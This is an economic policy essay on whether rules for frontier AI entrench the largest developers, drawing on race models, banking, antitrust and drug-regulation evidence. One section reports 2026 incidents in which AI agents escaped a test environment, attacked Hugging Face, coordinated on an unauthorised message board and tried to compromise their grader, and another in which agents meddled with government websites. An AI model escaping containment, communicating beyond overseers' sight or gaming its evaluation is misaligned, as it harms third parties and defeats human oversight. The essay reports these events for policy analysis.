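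They doubt that industry can regulate itself. FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator that Amodei and others have offered as a model, operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission and almost a century of securities law. AI has no equivalent of either, so officials improvise. Informal negotiations ended the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and the limit that the White House had reportedly sought on an OpenAI release. A company with Anthropic's contacts can negotiate this way, but a start-up might not get a meeting.

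A powerful agency would give the largest companies another body to lobby. Vipra and Korinek argue that concentration is likely to increase regulatory capture, because a few rich companies with a common interest can organise more easily than many small ones. The cost of scale may therefore explain both why the industry is concentrated and why critics are right to fear that its leaders will shape the rules in their own favour.

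### When a rule still matters in a concentrated industry

Compliance costs of $10 million a year are 1 per cent of the price of a $1 billion training run. A company that can raise $1 billion can find the extra $10 million, and a company that can't would stay out even without the regulation. The cost-of-scale argument is probably right for a challenger that trains from scratch and faces only paperwork and testing fees.

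The argument is weakest for challengers that avoid the billion-dollar cost of training a frontier model from scratch. Corrigan points out that a developer can skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from another company's open-weight model. Distillation is another shortcut. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West reported research in which distilled models copied the style of stronger models better than their abilities, but by 2026 Amodei thought distillation was helping Chinese developers narrow the gap. Challengers need these shortcuts more as frontier models become more expensive. A rule that in effect banned open weights could block the first shortcut without raising the cost of training from scratch.

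Delay can matter at any scale too, since a challenger's model loses value as newer ones appear.

A fall in the cost of compute would help show whether expense or regulation keeps challengers out. If it is expense, cheaper chips or better algorithms should bring new developers closer to the leaders even with a rule in force. If well-funded companies still hold back and cite the approval process, the rule is the more likely obstacle. Leaders would buy more of the cheaper compute too, so it is more useful to count the developers that come within, say, six months of the best model than those that match it.

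The point at which challengers give up helps show whether scale or regulation stopped them. Scale stopped a company that ran out of money or chips before it owed any regulatory duty, while regulation stopped one that trained a competitive model but shelved it because it couldn't get approval. Researchers should also count challengers that build on open models separately from those that train from scratch, because a rule could shut out the first group while the total number of developers barely changed.

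Amodei has an interest in blaming scaling laws for the industry's concentration, since they attribute his company's lead to technology rather than lobbying. But Corrigan gives much the same explanation and draws conclusions that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main investors, would strongly dislike, so the claim that scale concentrates the industry doesn't depend on Amodei's word. His claim that Anthropic's proposals help challengers needs checking rule by rule, and his support for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation counts against it.

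## The case that a few large developers are easier to oversee

If training costs leave only a few frontier developers, regulators may find that useful. An inspector can watch four laboratories more closely than forty. Large companies can pay for security and testing that a start-up can't afford. A small group can reach an agreement more easily and will notice sooner if a member breaks it. Most developers also rent their chips from a handful of cloud companies, so a government can enforce its rules through those companies. Someone who accepts this argument could admit that a rule entrenches the leaders and still support it, on the grounds that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of competition.

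### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Heim and colleagues developed the part about cloud companies in the most detail. They ask what regulators could do with a market that is already concentrated, but they don't recommend concentration. Customer checks at one cloud company would cover all the developers that rent from it, and regulators would supervise far fewer cloud companies than banks. Heim and colleagues would also make cloud companies responsible for protecting models from theft.

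Cloud companies already have much of the information needed for oversight. They bill customers for chip time, and can use those records to calculate the most FLOP a customer could have used. Traffic between machines can show whether they are working on the same job, and patterns of chip use help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. But a cloud company can't tell which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", in which the hardware certifies one fact about a job and hides the rest, would solve this problem. In 2024 nobody had fully tested it for that purpose.

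Heim and colleagues think a concentrated market makes it difficult for a developer to avoid detection by splitting a training run among several suppliers. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold lies just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten suppliers to keep each share below it, and there may not be ten with enough chips. Every new neocloud that can host a large run makes evasion a little easier, so oversight and competition conflict on this point.

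However, the ties between the largest cloud companies and the leading developers make oversight harder. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and a developer with a shared interest in rapid progress have unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistle-blowers and possibly antitrust limits on these partnerships. Their scheme works best with a few cloud companies that are independent of the developers they check. The industry does have only a few large cloud companies, but they are not very independent of the developers.

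### Large budgets and the incidents of 2026

Large companies can plausibly afford better security, and cloud companies add to the effect because their security spending protects all their customers. But in 2026, some of the most serious unauthorised actions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) came from the largest laboratories.

In July, hundreds of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had escaped a closed test environment attacked Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. About 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had meddled with US government websites (Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026)).

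These incidents show that a large budget was not enough to contain the most capable models. They also weaken the claim that the government can see what the industry is doing if only a few companies are involved. Anthropic disclosed its incident voluntarily, and the White House responded that notification was "not optional", but no law had yet given federal inspectors a routine way to discover such incidents themselves. The incidents don't show that small developers would have been safer. A start-up rarely has a model this capable or the chips to run 1,200 copies of it, and it might not notice or report a break-in. Nobody can compare accident rates without knowing how many such tests each company runs.

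### A model of the race

With fewer developers, each might also take more care because it would feel less pressure to hurry. The best-known formal version of this idea is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

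Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, and let five teams all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5*s* more to the team than watching a rival win, so its expected gain is 0.005*s*. But the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now 0.01 less likely to succeed, so its expected loss is 0.002. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = 0.4. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing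 only its own choice, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

With two teams, the gain from cutting safety is the same, but the expected loss rises to 0.005 because each team already had an even chance of winning. Neither team benefits from being less than completely safe, so the risk is zero. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

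In this version of the model the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is higher, so enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5, while two teams that regard each other's success as a disaster face a 50 per cent risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but also building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A government that wanted a safer race could try those last three measures before reducing the number of competitors.

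The result also depends on what the teams know. These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 22% |

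When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Information can also be harmful, because a leader who learns that its rivals are close behind has an incentive to cut corners. This might be a reason to send test results to a regulator in confidence rather than publish them, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

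These numbers depend on the model's assumptions that the race has one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. In practice the lead has changed hands, companies that fall behind keep selling models, and OpenAI's agents did their damage in a test, before any company had won. If every developer can cause a disaster, additional developers may add more risk than the model estimates. On the other hand, a company that expects to be selling products next year has a reputation to protect, unlike the teams in the model. The model also draws every team's capability from the same range, whereas a real newcomer may be too far behind to worry the leader.

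The model's most important omission for this argument is a regulator. The teams choose their own safety levels, and nobody inspects them. If a law could enforce a minimum level, the number of teams would matter mainly because of the cost of checking them. The model therefore supports the claim that rivalry can make developers careless, but it can't show that two developers are easier to inspect than five. It also assumes that a successful AI is equally good for the world whoever controls it.

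### Concentration and stability in banking

Banking offers the nearest measured comparison, because economists have long disagreed about whether a few large banks are safer than many small ones. Some argue that large banks are safer because they earn higher profits, which they would lose by failing, and because officials can monitor a few banks more easily. Others argue that large banks take more risk because they expect the state to rescue them.

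In *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises*, Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) studied 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. Countries with more concentrated banking systems were less likely to have a systemic crisis, even after controlling for differences in regulation, institutions and economic conditions. This supports the oversight argument, but it doesn't show that easier monitoring was the reason. Large banks may also have survived because they lent to a wider range of customers.

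The same study provides the data most favourable to concentration, yet it also found that crises were more common in countries whose rules and institutions held back competition. Letting an industry concentrate through economies of scale is therefore different from protecting its leading firms from new competitors.

Critics challenged both the theory and the evidence that concentrated banking systems are more stable. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects. Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe (2009), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, gauged competition in 45 countries by how closely banks' revenues followed their costs. They found fewer crises in more competitive systems and, contrary to the earlier evidence, more crises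 in more concentrated ones. Whether concentration appears to help or harm stability thus depends on the sample and the method, so the banking research is a poor basis for accepting entrenchment in AI on grounds of safety.

The comparison with banks is also limited because bank failures are common enough to count, and banks fail partly because depositors panic, which has no close parallel in AI. But a few AI developers that make up most of the industry and share a weakness could probably fail together, as Iceland's three main banks did within a week in October 2008.

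### Agreement among a few companies

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, showing how easily a small group can agree on something. The text, 308 words long according to the Associated Press, calls on advanced laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The White House did not directly answer questions about how it would check that they did.

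Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, noted that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had included specific guidelines for testing and transparency. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety post at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". The signing is therefore good evidence that six companies can agree in public, but almost no evidence that they can agree on anything that requires sacrifice. The accord also left out Amazon and Microsoft, two of the cloud companies on which a scheme like Heim and colleagues' would depend.

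Holland & Knight explains that a joint slowdown in AI development could fall under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to reduce output. A separate law on joint research offers only partial protection, so Amodei asked for what he called a narrow waiver. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

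Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether an agreement among AI companies to slow down is illegal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that existing law protects them. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by asking to slow down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures that might have slowed releases as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports both views and recalls a European case that should worry supporters of an antitrust waiver. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

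Officials have been sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, didn't see the need for an exemption, saying that his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

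Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* helps explain how Lehane and Amodei could both be right. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning would probably cover warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases. So companies might need a waiver to agree on a joint pace, but may not need one to discuss safety.

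Shared safety standards can still affect competition. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, argues that a company that helps set the test for a dangerous capability has some influence over when a rival's model passes it. A limit set by Congress or an agency would avoid part of this problem, since companies that obey a law have not made a deal with one another. It would also bind developers that had refused to adopt the shared standards, though they would still have reason to ask who advised officials on where to set the limit.

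### The regulator's dependence on the regulated

A regulator with only four or five companies to oversee may come to depend on them for information, staff and money. The best current example is the plan for embedded evaluators, outside experts who have the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Anthropic has committed to hosting them, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

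Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If evaluators earned as much as the company's staff, the money would have to come from the same investors who back the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Concentration makes the problem worse, because an evaluator with only four clients would depend heavily on each one.

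In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake, so the leading companies disagree about what would benefit them.

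A self-regulatory body might hire experts faster than a government department and pay them better. But FINRA depends on the securities laws and the government agency that supervises it, and Ramzanali and Lenhart add that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with a supervising agency, and expects an AI version without one to be weaker. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies under public oversight.

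FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, so it can expel one with little effect on its budget or the market. A self-regulatory AI body with five members would have trouble expelling any of them. Its members would also write the rules knowing which rival each clause would hurt.

The government may also depend on the large developers. The Associated Press noted that Trump has staked his political capital on the AI industry's success. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, while Ferguson sits on a presidential task force meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. An official with both jobs may hesitate to shut down one of the few companies that make the country dominant.

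### Who controls the off switch

In June 2026, however, the government did act against one of the leaders, when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it included those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

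The suspension is strong evidence that a government can quickly stop a model that runs on a company's own servers. It is weaker evidence for having only a few developers. The same order would have worked against a small American company that hosted its model, and it would have failed against an open-weight model from a company of any size. The order was effective because the model was hosted centrally, which could also be true of models in a competitive industry.

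It also showed the risk of relying on a single point of control. Officials feared that users could get around safeguards meant to restrict some cybersecurity work. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. If the officials were wrong, every business that had built Fable 5 into its products suffered for their mistake. A single order can disrupt more customers when more of them depend on one developer. Sastry and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit remote shutdown mechanisms or steal the records that regulators gather in one place.

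A government may also use its influence for its own benefit. In the spring of 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, an earlier version of the suspended model. One concern was that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and another was that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both the US government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that officials had no specific authority to block the model. Anthropic could have refused, but its relationship with the administration was already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described the result as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The request may have been sensible on security grounds, but the government was also a customer seeking priority.

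Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider much worse abuses in *AI-Enabled Coups*, one of the fullest studies of how AI could concentrate power. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The study identifies three sources of danger: AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer builds into its models, and a small group's exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A small industry makes exclusive access more likely. It may also make hidden loyalties easier to find, because auditors would have fewer models to examine, provided the auditors don't answer to the people they are investigating.

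This risk is speculative, and no one has measured its probability, but it affects how a government should design oversight. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several parties to share access to the most powerful systems, with independent audits and clear rules on their use. Sastry and colleagues considered requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run, though they warned that too many vetoes could also stop useful work. Both ideas would spread control over the models without requiring more companies to build them.

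## When a rule helps the firms it burdens

Critics and defenders of compute rules both accept that a large developer can absorb costs that would put a small one out of business. Economists have studied when that difference is large enough for a firm to gain from a rule that costs it money. This work goes back to George Stigler, who in 1971 proposed treating regulation as something interest groups demand and politicians supply. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) contrasts this with the usual view at the time, that regulation came from a selfless concern for the common good.

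Stigler's central thesis was that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (Marginal Revolution, *Quote of the Day*, 2018), though he allowed that governments sometimes force regulation on an industry. His thesis concerns where rules come from and treats an industry as having a single interest. The dispute over compute rules is mostly about firms within an industry, so the later work on rivals' costs is more useful here.

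### A wage that small mines could not afford

*Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (Williamson, 1968) examines the Pennington case, a lawsuit in which a small American coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large producers had agreed on an industry-wide wage to drive small mines out of business. The large producers would pay the wage too, but they had mechanised, so a wage rise added less to their cost per ton.

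For example, suppose a large coal producer needs one hour of labour per ton and a small mine needs three. A wage rise of $2 an hour adds $2 to the large producer's cost per ton and $6 to the small mine's. If the price of coal then rises by $4 a ton, the large producer makes $2 more on each ton and the small mine makes $2 less.

In general, let *q* be a firm's output, Δ*p* the rise in the price at which it can still sell that output, and Δ*C* the rise in its total cost. The firm gains if

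Δ*p* × *q* > Δ*C*

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that in a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals, the dominant firm benefits from a cost increase when the price rises by more than its own average cost does. It can then usually gain still more by changing its output.

How far the price rises depends on the market. In Salop and Scheffman's model, if the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) rises by Δ*m*, then

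Δ*p* = Δ*m* × (1 − *σ*)*s* / [(1 − *σ*)*s* + *d*]

Here *σ* is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, small firms raise output by *s* per cent and customers cut their purchases by *d* per cent. With *σ* = 0.5, *s* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, two-thirds of the small mines' extra $6 is passed on in the price, which gives the $4 above. If the large producer already has 90 per cent of the market, the price rises by only about $1.70 and the producer loses money on the wage rise, so a leader with few rivals left has less to gain from burdening them. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the price can't rise at all.

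Salop and Scheffman thought this strategy more credible than selling below cost to drive out a competitor, because the dominant firm can profit immediately, even if no rival goes out of business. They gave mandatory product standards as an example, since a standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

### Fixed costs and the number of competitors

Marginal costs affect prices directly. A developer that must run a safety filter on every answer spends more on each one and will charge more or sell less. An annual audit is a fixed cost that stays the same however many answers the developer sells, so it gives the developer no reason to turn away a customer whose payment covers the cost of serving them. A fixed cost raises prices only if it causes a firm to leave the market or a newcomer to stay out.

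Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a firm can profit from a rule that raises fixed costs, even if its own costs rise as much as its competitors' do. Suppose three identical developers each earn $900 million a year before fixed costs. If there were two developers, each would earn $1.6 billion, because they would have more customers and compete less fiercely, and if there were four, each would earn $576 million. (The figures are invented, but their proportions follow a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce.) With fixed costs of $800 million, each of the three makes a profit of $100 million, and a fourth would lose money.

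A new rule then adds $150 million to every developer's fixed costs. Three developers can no longer break even, so one leaves, and the remaining two make $650 million each. A rule costing each developer less than $100 million would drive nobody out and only reduce everyone's profits, while one costing more than $700 million would leave the two survivors worse off than before.

All three developers in this example are large, so an exemption for small firms would make no difference. The outcome depends on how close the weakest one is to leaving the market. The model also assumes that the firm pushing for the rule will stay, which a company would want to be sure of before lobbying for higher costs. The firm with the least cash seems most likely to leave.

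Bartel and Thomas (1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, tested the idea with data on how American workplace safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits. They separated the direct cost of obeying a rule from its indirect effect, the advantage a firm gets when the rule burdens its competitors more. If the indirect effect is larger, the firm gains from the rule overall.

### A fee, a queue and an exemption

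The next example also uses invented numbers. One developer spends $10 billion a year and has $8 billion in sales. A challenger spends $100 million a year, has just finished its first model and has $50 million in the bank.

Suppose a large AI developer spends $10 billion a year and a challenger spends $100 million. A rule requires each to spend $20 million a year on evaluations and paperwork, which is 0.2 per cent of the large developer's spending and 20 per cent of the challenger's. If the challenger gives up, the large developer recovers its $20 million by raising prices a quarter of one per cent. That is a small increase, but a challenger with no sales may not have been keeping prices down.

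If firms also had to wait six months for approval before selling a new model, the challenger would spend $50 million on staff and chips during the wait, with nothing to sell. Including the $20 million duty, it would spend $10 million a month and run out of money after five months. It could ask investors for more, but its main asset would be a model that officials might still reject.

The large developer loses more in dollars. Suppose its new model would have brought in an extra $900 million during those six months. That is 18 times the challenger's loss, but the large developer can keep selling its old model while it waits.

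| Rule | Cost to the large developer | Cost to the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million annual duty | $20 million (0.2% of yearly spending) | $20 million (20%) |
| Duty and six-month wait | $920 million (9.2%) | $70 million (70%) |
| Duty and wait, challenger exempt | $920 million (9.2%) | Nothing |

With the wait included, the large developer would have to raise prices by 11.5 per cent for a year to come out ahead. The wait may therefore protect its lead but reduce its profits, so a leading company might sincerely oppose a rule that entrenches it.

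Exempting the challenger reverses the result. The challenger can sell its model immediately while the large developer has to wait, and it may gain some of the $900 million in lost sales. The critics and Amodei could therefore both be right about different drafts of the same bill.

An exemption can discourage a challenger from growing. Suppose it ends once a developer spends $500 million a year, and each dollar spent beyond that point would add 50 cents to profit. The developer would have to spend another $40 million to earn back the $20 million duty, so it would not choose to spend between $500 million and $540 million. If it lacks the money or customers to go further, it will stop at the threshold. A review that begins at the same threshold widens this range. Lawmakers can narrow it by phasing duties in gradually as spending rises.

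A training-compute threshold creates the same incentive to keep a single training run below it. A developer trying to match the leaders can't stay under a threshold far below the compute the leaders use, so the incentive is strongest for followers that could sell a slightly weaker model almost as well.

### What firms of different sizes pay

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their wage bills on compliance, as they would if it were purely a fixed cost. The study rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the ratings with official data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that paid for compliance. The average was between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent, depending on how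 broadly compliance was defined.

The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms of about that size spent a share 47 per cent higher than the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than the largest. The smallest firms' share was therefore about a fifth lower than the largest firms'.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions, which small firms lose as they grow. Beyond 500 employees, firms can save by handing compliance to specialists. The researchers found no evidence that lighter inspection of small firms played a sizeable role in the pattern. They cite other research, mostly from Europe, finding that size-based rules left too many firms below an efficient size and too few mid-sized ones, as the $500 million example would predict.

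For AI, the finding suggests looking most closely at developers that have just outgrown their exemptions. But it is an average across all kinds of American regulation, and the number of employees is a poor measure of an AI developer's size, since a developer may spend far more on chips than on staff. The measure also omits the one-time cost of learning the rules and any profits lost through waiting or uncertainty. In the example, it would include most of the $20 million duty but none of the sales lost in the queue. These omissions probably matter more to a start-up than to an established firm.

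### Which firms ask for regulation

If rules can hurt rivals more than leaders, large firms should sometimes lobby for them. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models firms that differ in productivity but all pay the same fixed cost to comply with a new rule. That cost drives out the least productive firms, and their customers move to the rest. In the model, a surviving firm's profits rise if its sales are above the average for all the survivors. A rule that raises every firm's marginal costs by the same percentage leaves profits unchanged, so no firm has a reason to lobby for it.

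They tested the idea on the mandatory lobbying reports that American companies filed from 1999 to 2020. They read about 3,000 themselves. Among those with a clear position, 1,434 favoured stricter rules and 387 opposed them. They then trained a classification program on these examples and applied it to nearly 128,000 reports.

In the main estimates of the 2024 analysis, larger firms were more likely to support regulation, but a firm with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to do so. Of the reports the program could classify, it labelled about 97 per cent as supportive, compared with 79 per cent in the hand-read sample, so there was little variation in support that firm size could explain.

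In a newer version covering more than 20,000 reports, Macedoni and Weinberger find a much stronger link. Among firms with similar amounts of capital, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales is associated with a 12-point increase in the likelihood of support. The direction of the result is the same, but its size evidently depends heavily on how the researchers sort the reports.

Their example of the mechanism is a 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported it. Smaller cigarette makers opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

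Large firms could have other motives for supporting rules, such as shaping the details, advertising their quality or improving their reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger found that the link between firm size and support for rules didn't change when they accounted for lobbying budgets, research spending and social responsibility ratings. They also found that more small firms closed when regulation of an industry increased. They don't claim that this proves regulation caused the closures, since a declining industry might lose small firms and attract regulators at the same time.

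The findings apply only loosely to AI companies. The sample includes only firms that have public accounts, lobby and state a position, which excludes most start-ups. Firms with heavy debt and hard-to-reuse equipment tended to oppose regulation, while those whose value lay in intellectual property were more favourable. A leading AI company may have valuable models and also owe billions for data centres, so its position is hard to predict from the study. The study also doesn't show what any particular company wants from a compute rule, or whether the rule would keep competitors out.

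### When the theory predicts no entrenchment

A fixed cost has no effect on competition if, as in the cost-of-scale argument, no challenger is close enough to the margin for the cost to change whether it competes. Case studies of medicines, nuclear power and banking can show how often real rules came near that margin, and actual AI compliance costs will show whether $20 million is a sensible figure.

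Delay is similar. If investors believe a challenger's model will be approved and will still be worth selling six months later, they will lend it the money to wait. The delay then reduces the challenger's profit but does not put it out of business. Such a loan is harder to get in AI because models lose value quickly.

Leading developers also can't profit from higher costs if their customers can switch to suppliers the rule doesn't cover. If a rule covers only American developers and customers can easily switch to open-weight models from abroad, a price rise would mostly send them to those models. The rule might still protect the leading American developers from an American start-up, but all of them would lose business to foreign developers.

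A rule that drives out a developer may not keep it out. Macedoni and Weinberger's model leaves out the effect of regulation on innovation, and the three-developer example assumes that fixed costs never change. After the rule in that example, a third developer would lose $50 million a year. If a better training method cut the original $800 million of fixed costs by just over 6 per cent, the third developer could return. Algorithms often improve by more than that in a year, although the leaders benefit from better algorithms too.

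## How regulation changed competition in medicines, nuclear power, banking and online data

Economists have studied whether strict regulation kept firms from competing in medicines, nuclear power, banking and online data. Other things were also changing in all four industries, so each estimate is only as reliable as the researchers' assumptions about what would have happened without the rules.

### The 1962 drug law

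From 1938, American drug makers had to show that a new medicine was safe. They could start selling it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it within a fixed period of at most 180 days. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. It also removed the time limit, so companies had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug.

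Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model in which companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors are growing, and fewer when plenty of drugs already exist. The model predicted that companies would introduce about 41 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before) each year after 1962, but they introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law and estimated that its net cost to consumers equalled a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines. That estimate left out any gain in safety.

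A forecast like this attributes to the law the effects of everything the model omits. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) listed four other possible explanations for the fall in new drugs. The discoveries of the 1950s might have used up the easy opportunities. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. Better toxicology might have made testing more expensive. The missing drugs might also have been mostly useless, but the share of drug sales that came from new chemical entities fell almost as steeply as their number, which counts against that explanation.

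To separate the law's effect from other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had harmed patients there, but Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The ratio suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In their full estimates, regulation raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise.

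British companies also sold drugs in America, so the 1962 law probably raised their costs too, and the comparison may understate its effect. But the British figures began only in 1960, so two unusually good years could have distorted the baseline. Later events support the method. After Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its research productivity fell by more than half, compared with about a quarter in the United States.

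### Who still introduced new drugs

Higher costs for every company don't show that large companies gained. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) examined which companies were still introducing drugs, and measured each company's innovation by the sales of its new drugs in their first three years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
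| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

By the end of the 1960s the four largest drug companies accounted for almost half of innovation, twice their earlier share. Their share of the total market had not grown, so market shares alone would not have shown this change. The fall in the number of innovating companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because fewer drugs usually come from fewer companies, and the number of drugs fell faster than the number of companies.

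Grabowski and Vernon thought that large multinationals coped better with FDA review because they could sell their drugs abroad while they waited for approval. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs on sale in Britain had reached the American market first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds had reached Britain first or had not reached the American market at all. A company without foreign operations could license its drug to a company abroad, but it had to find a partner and share the income.

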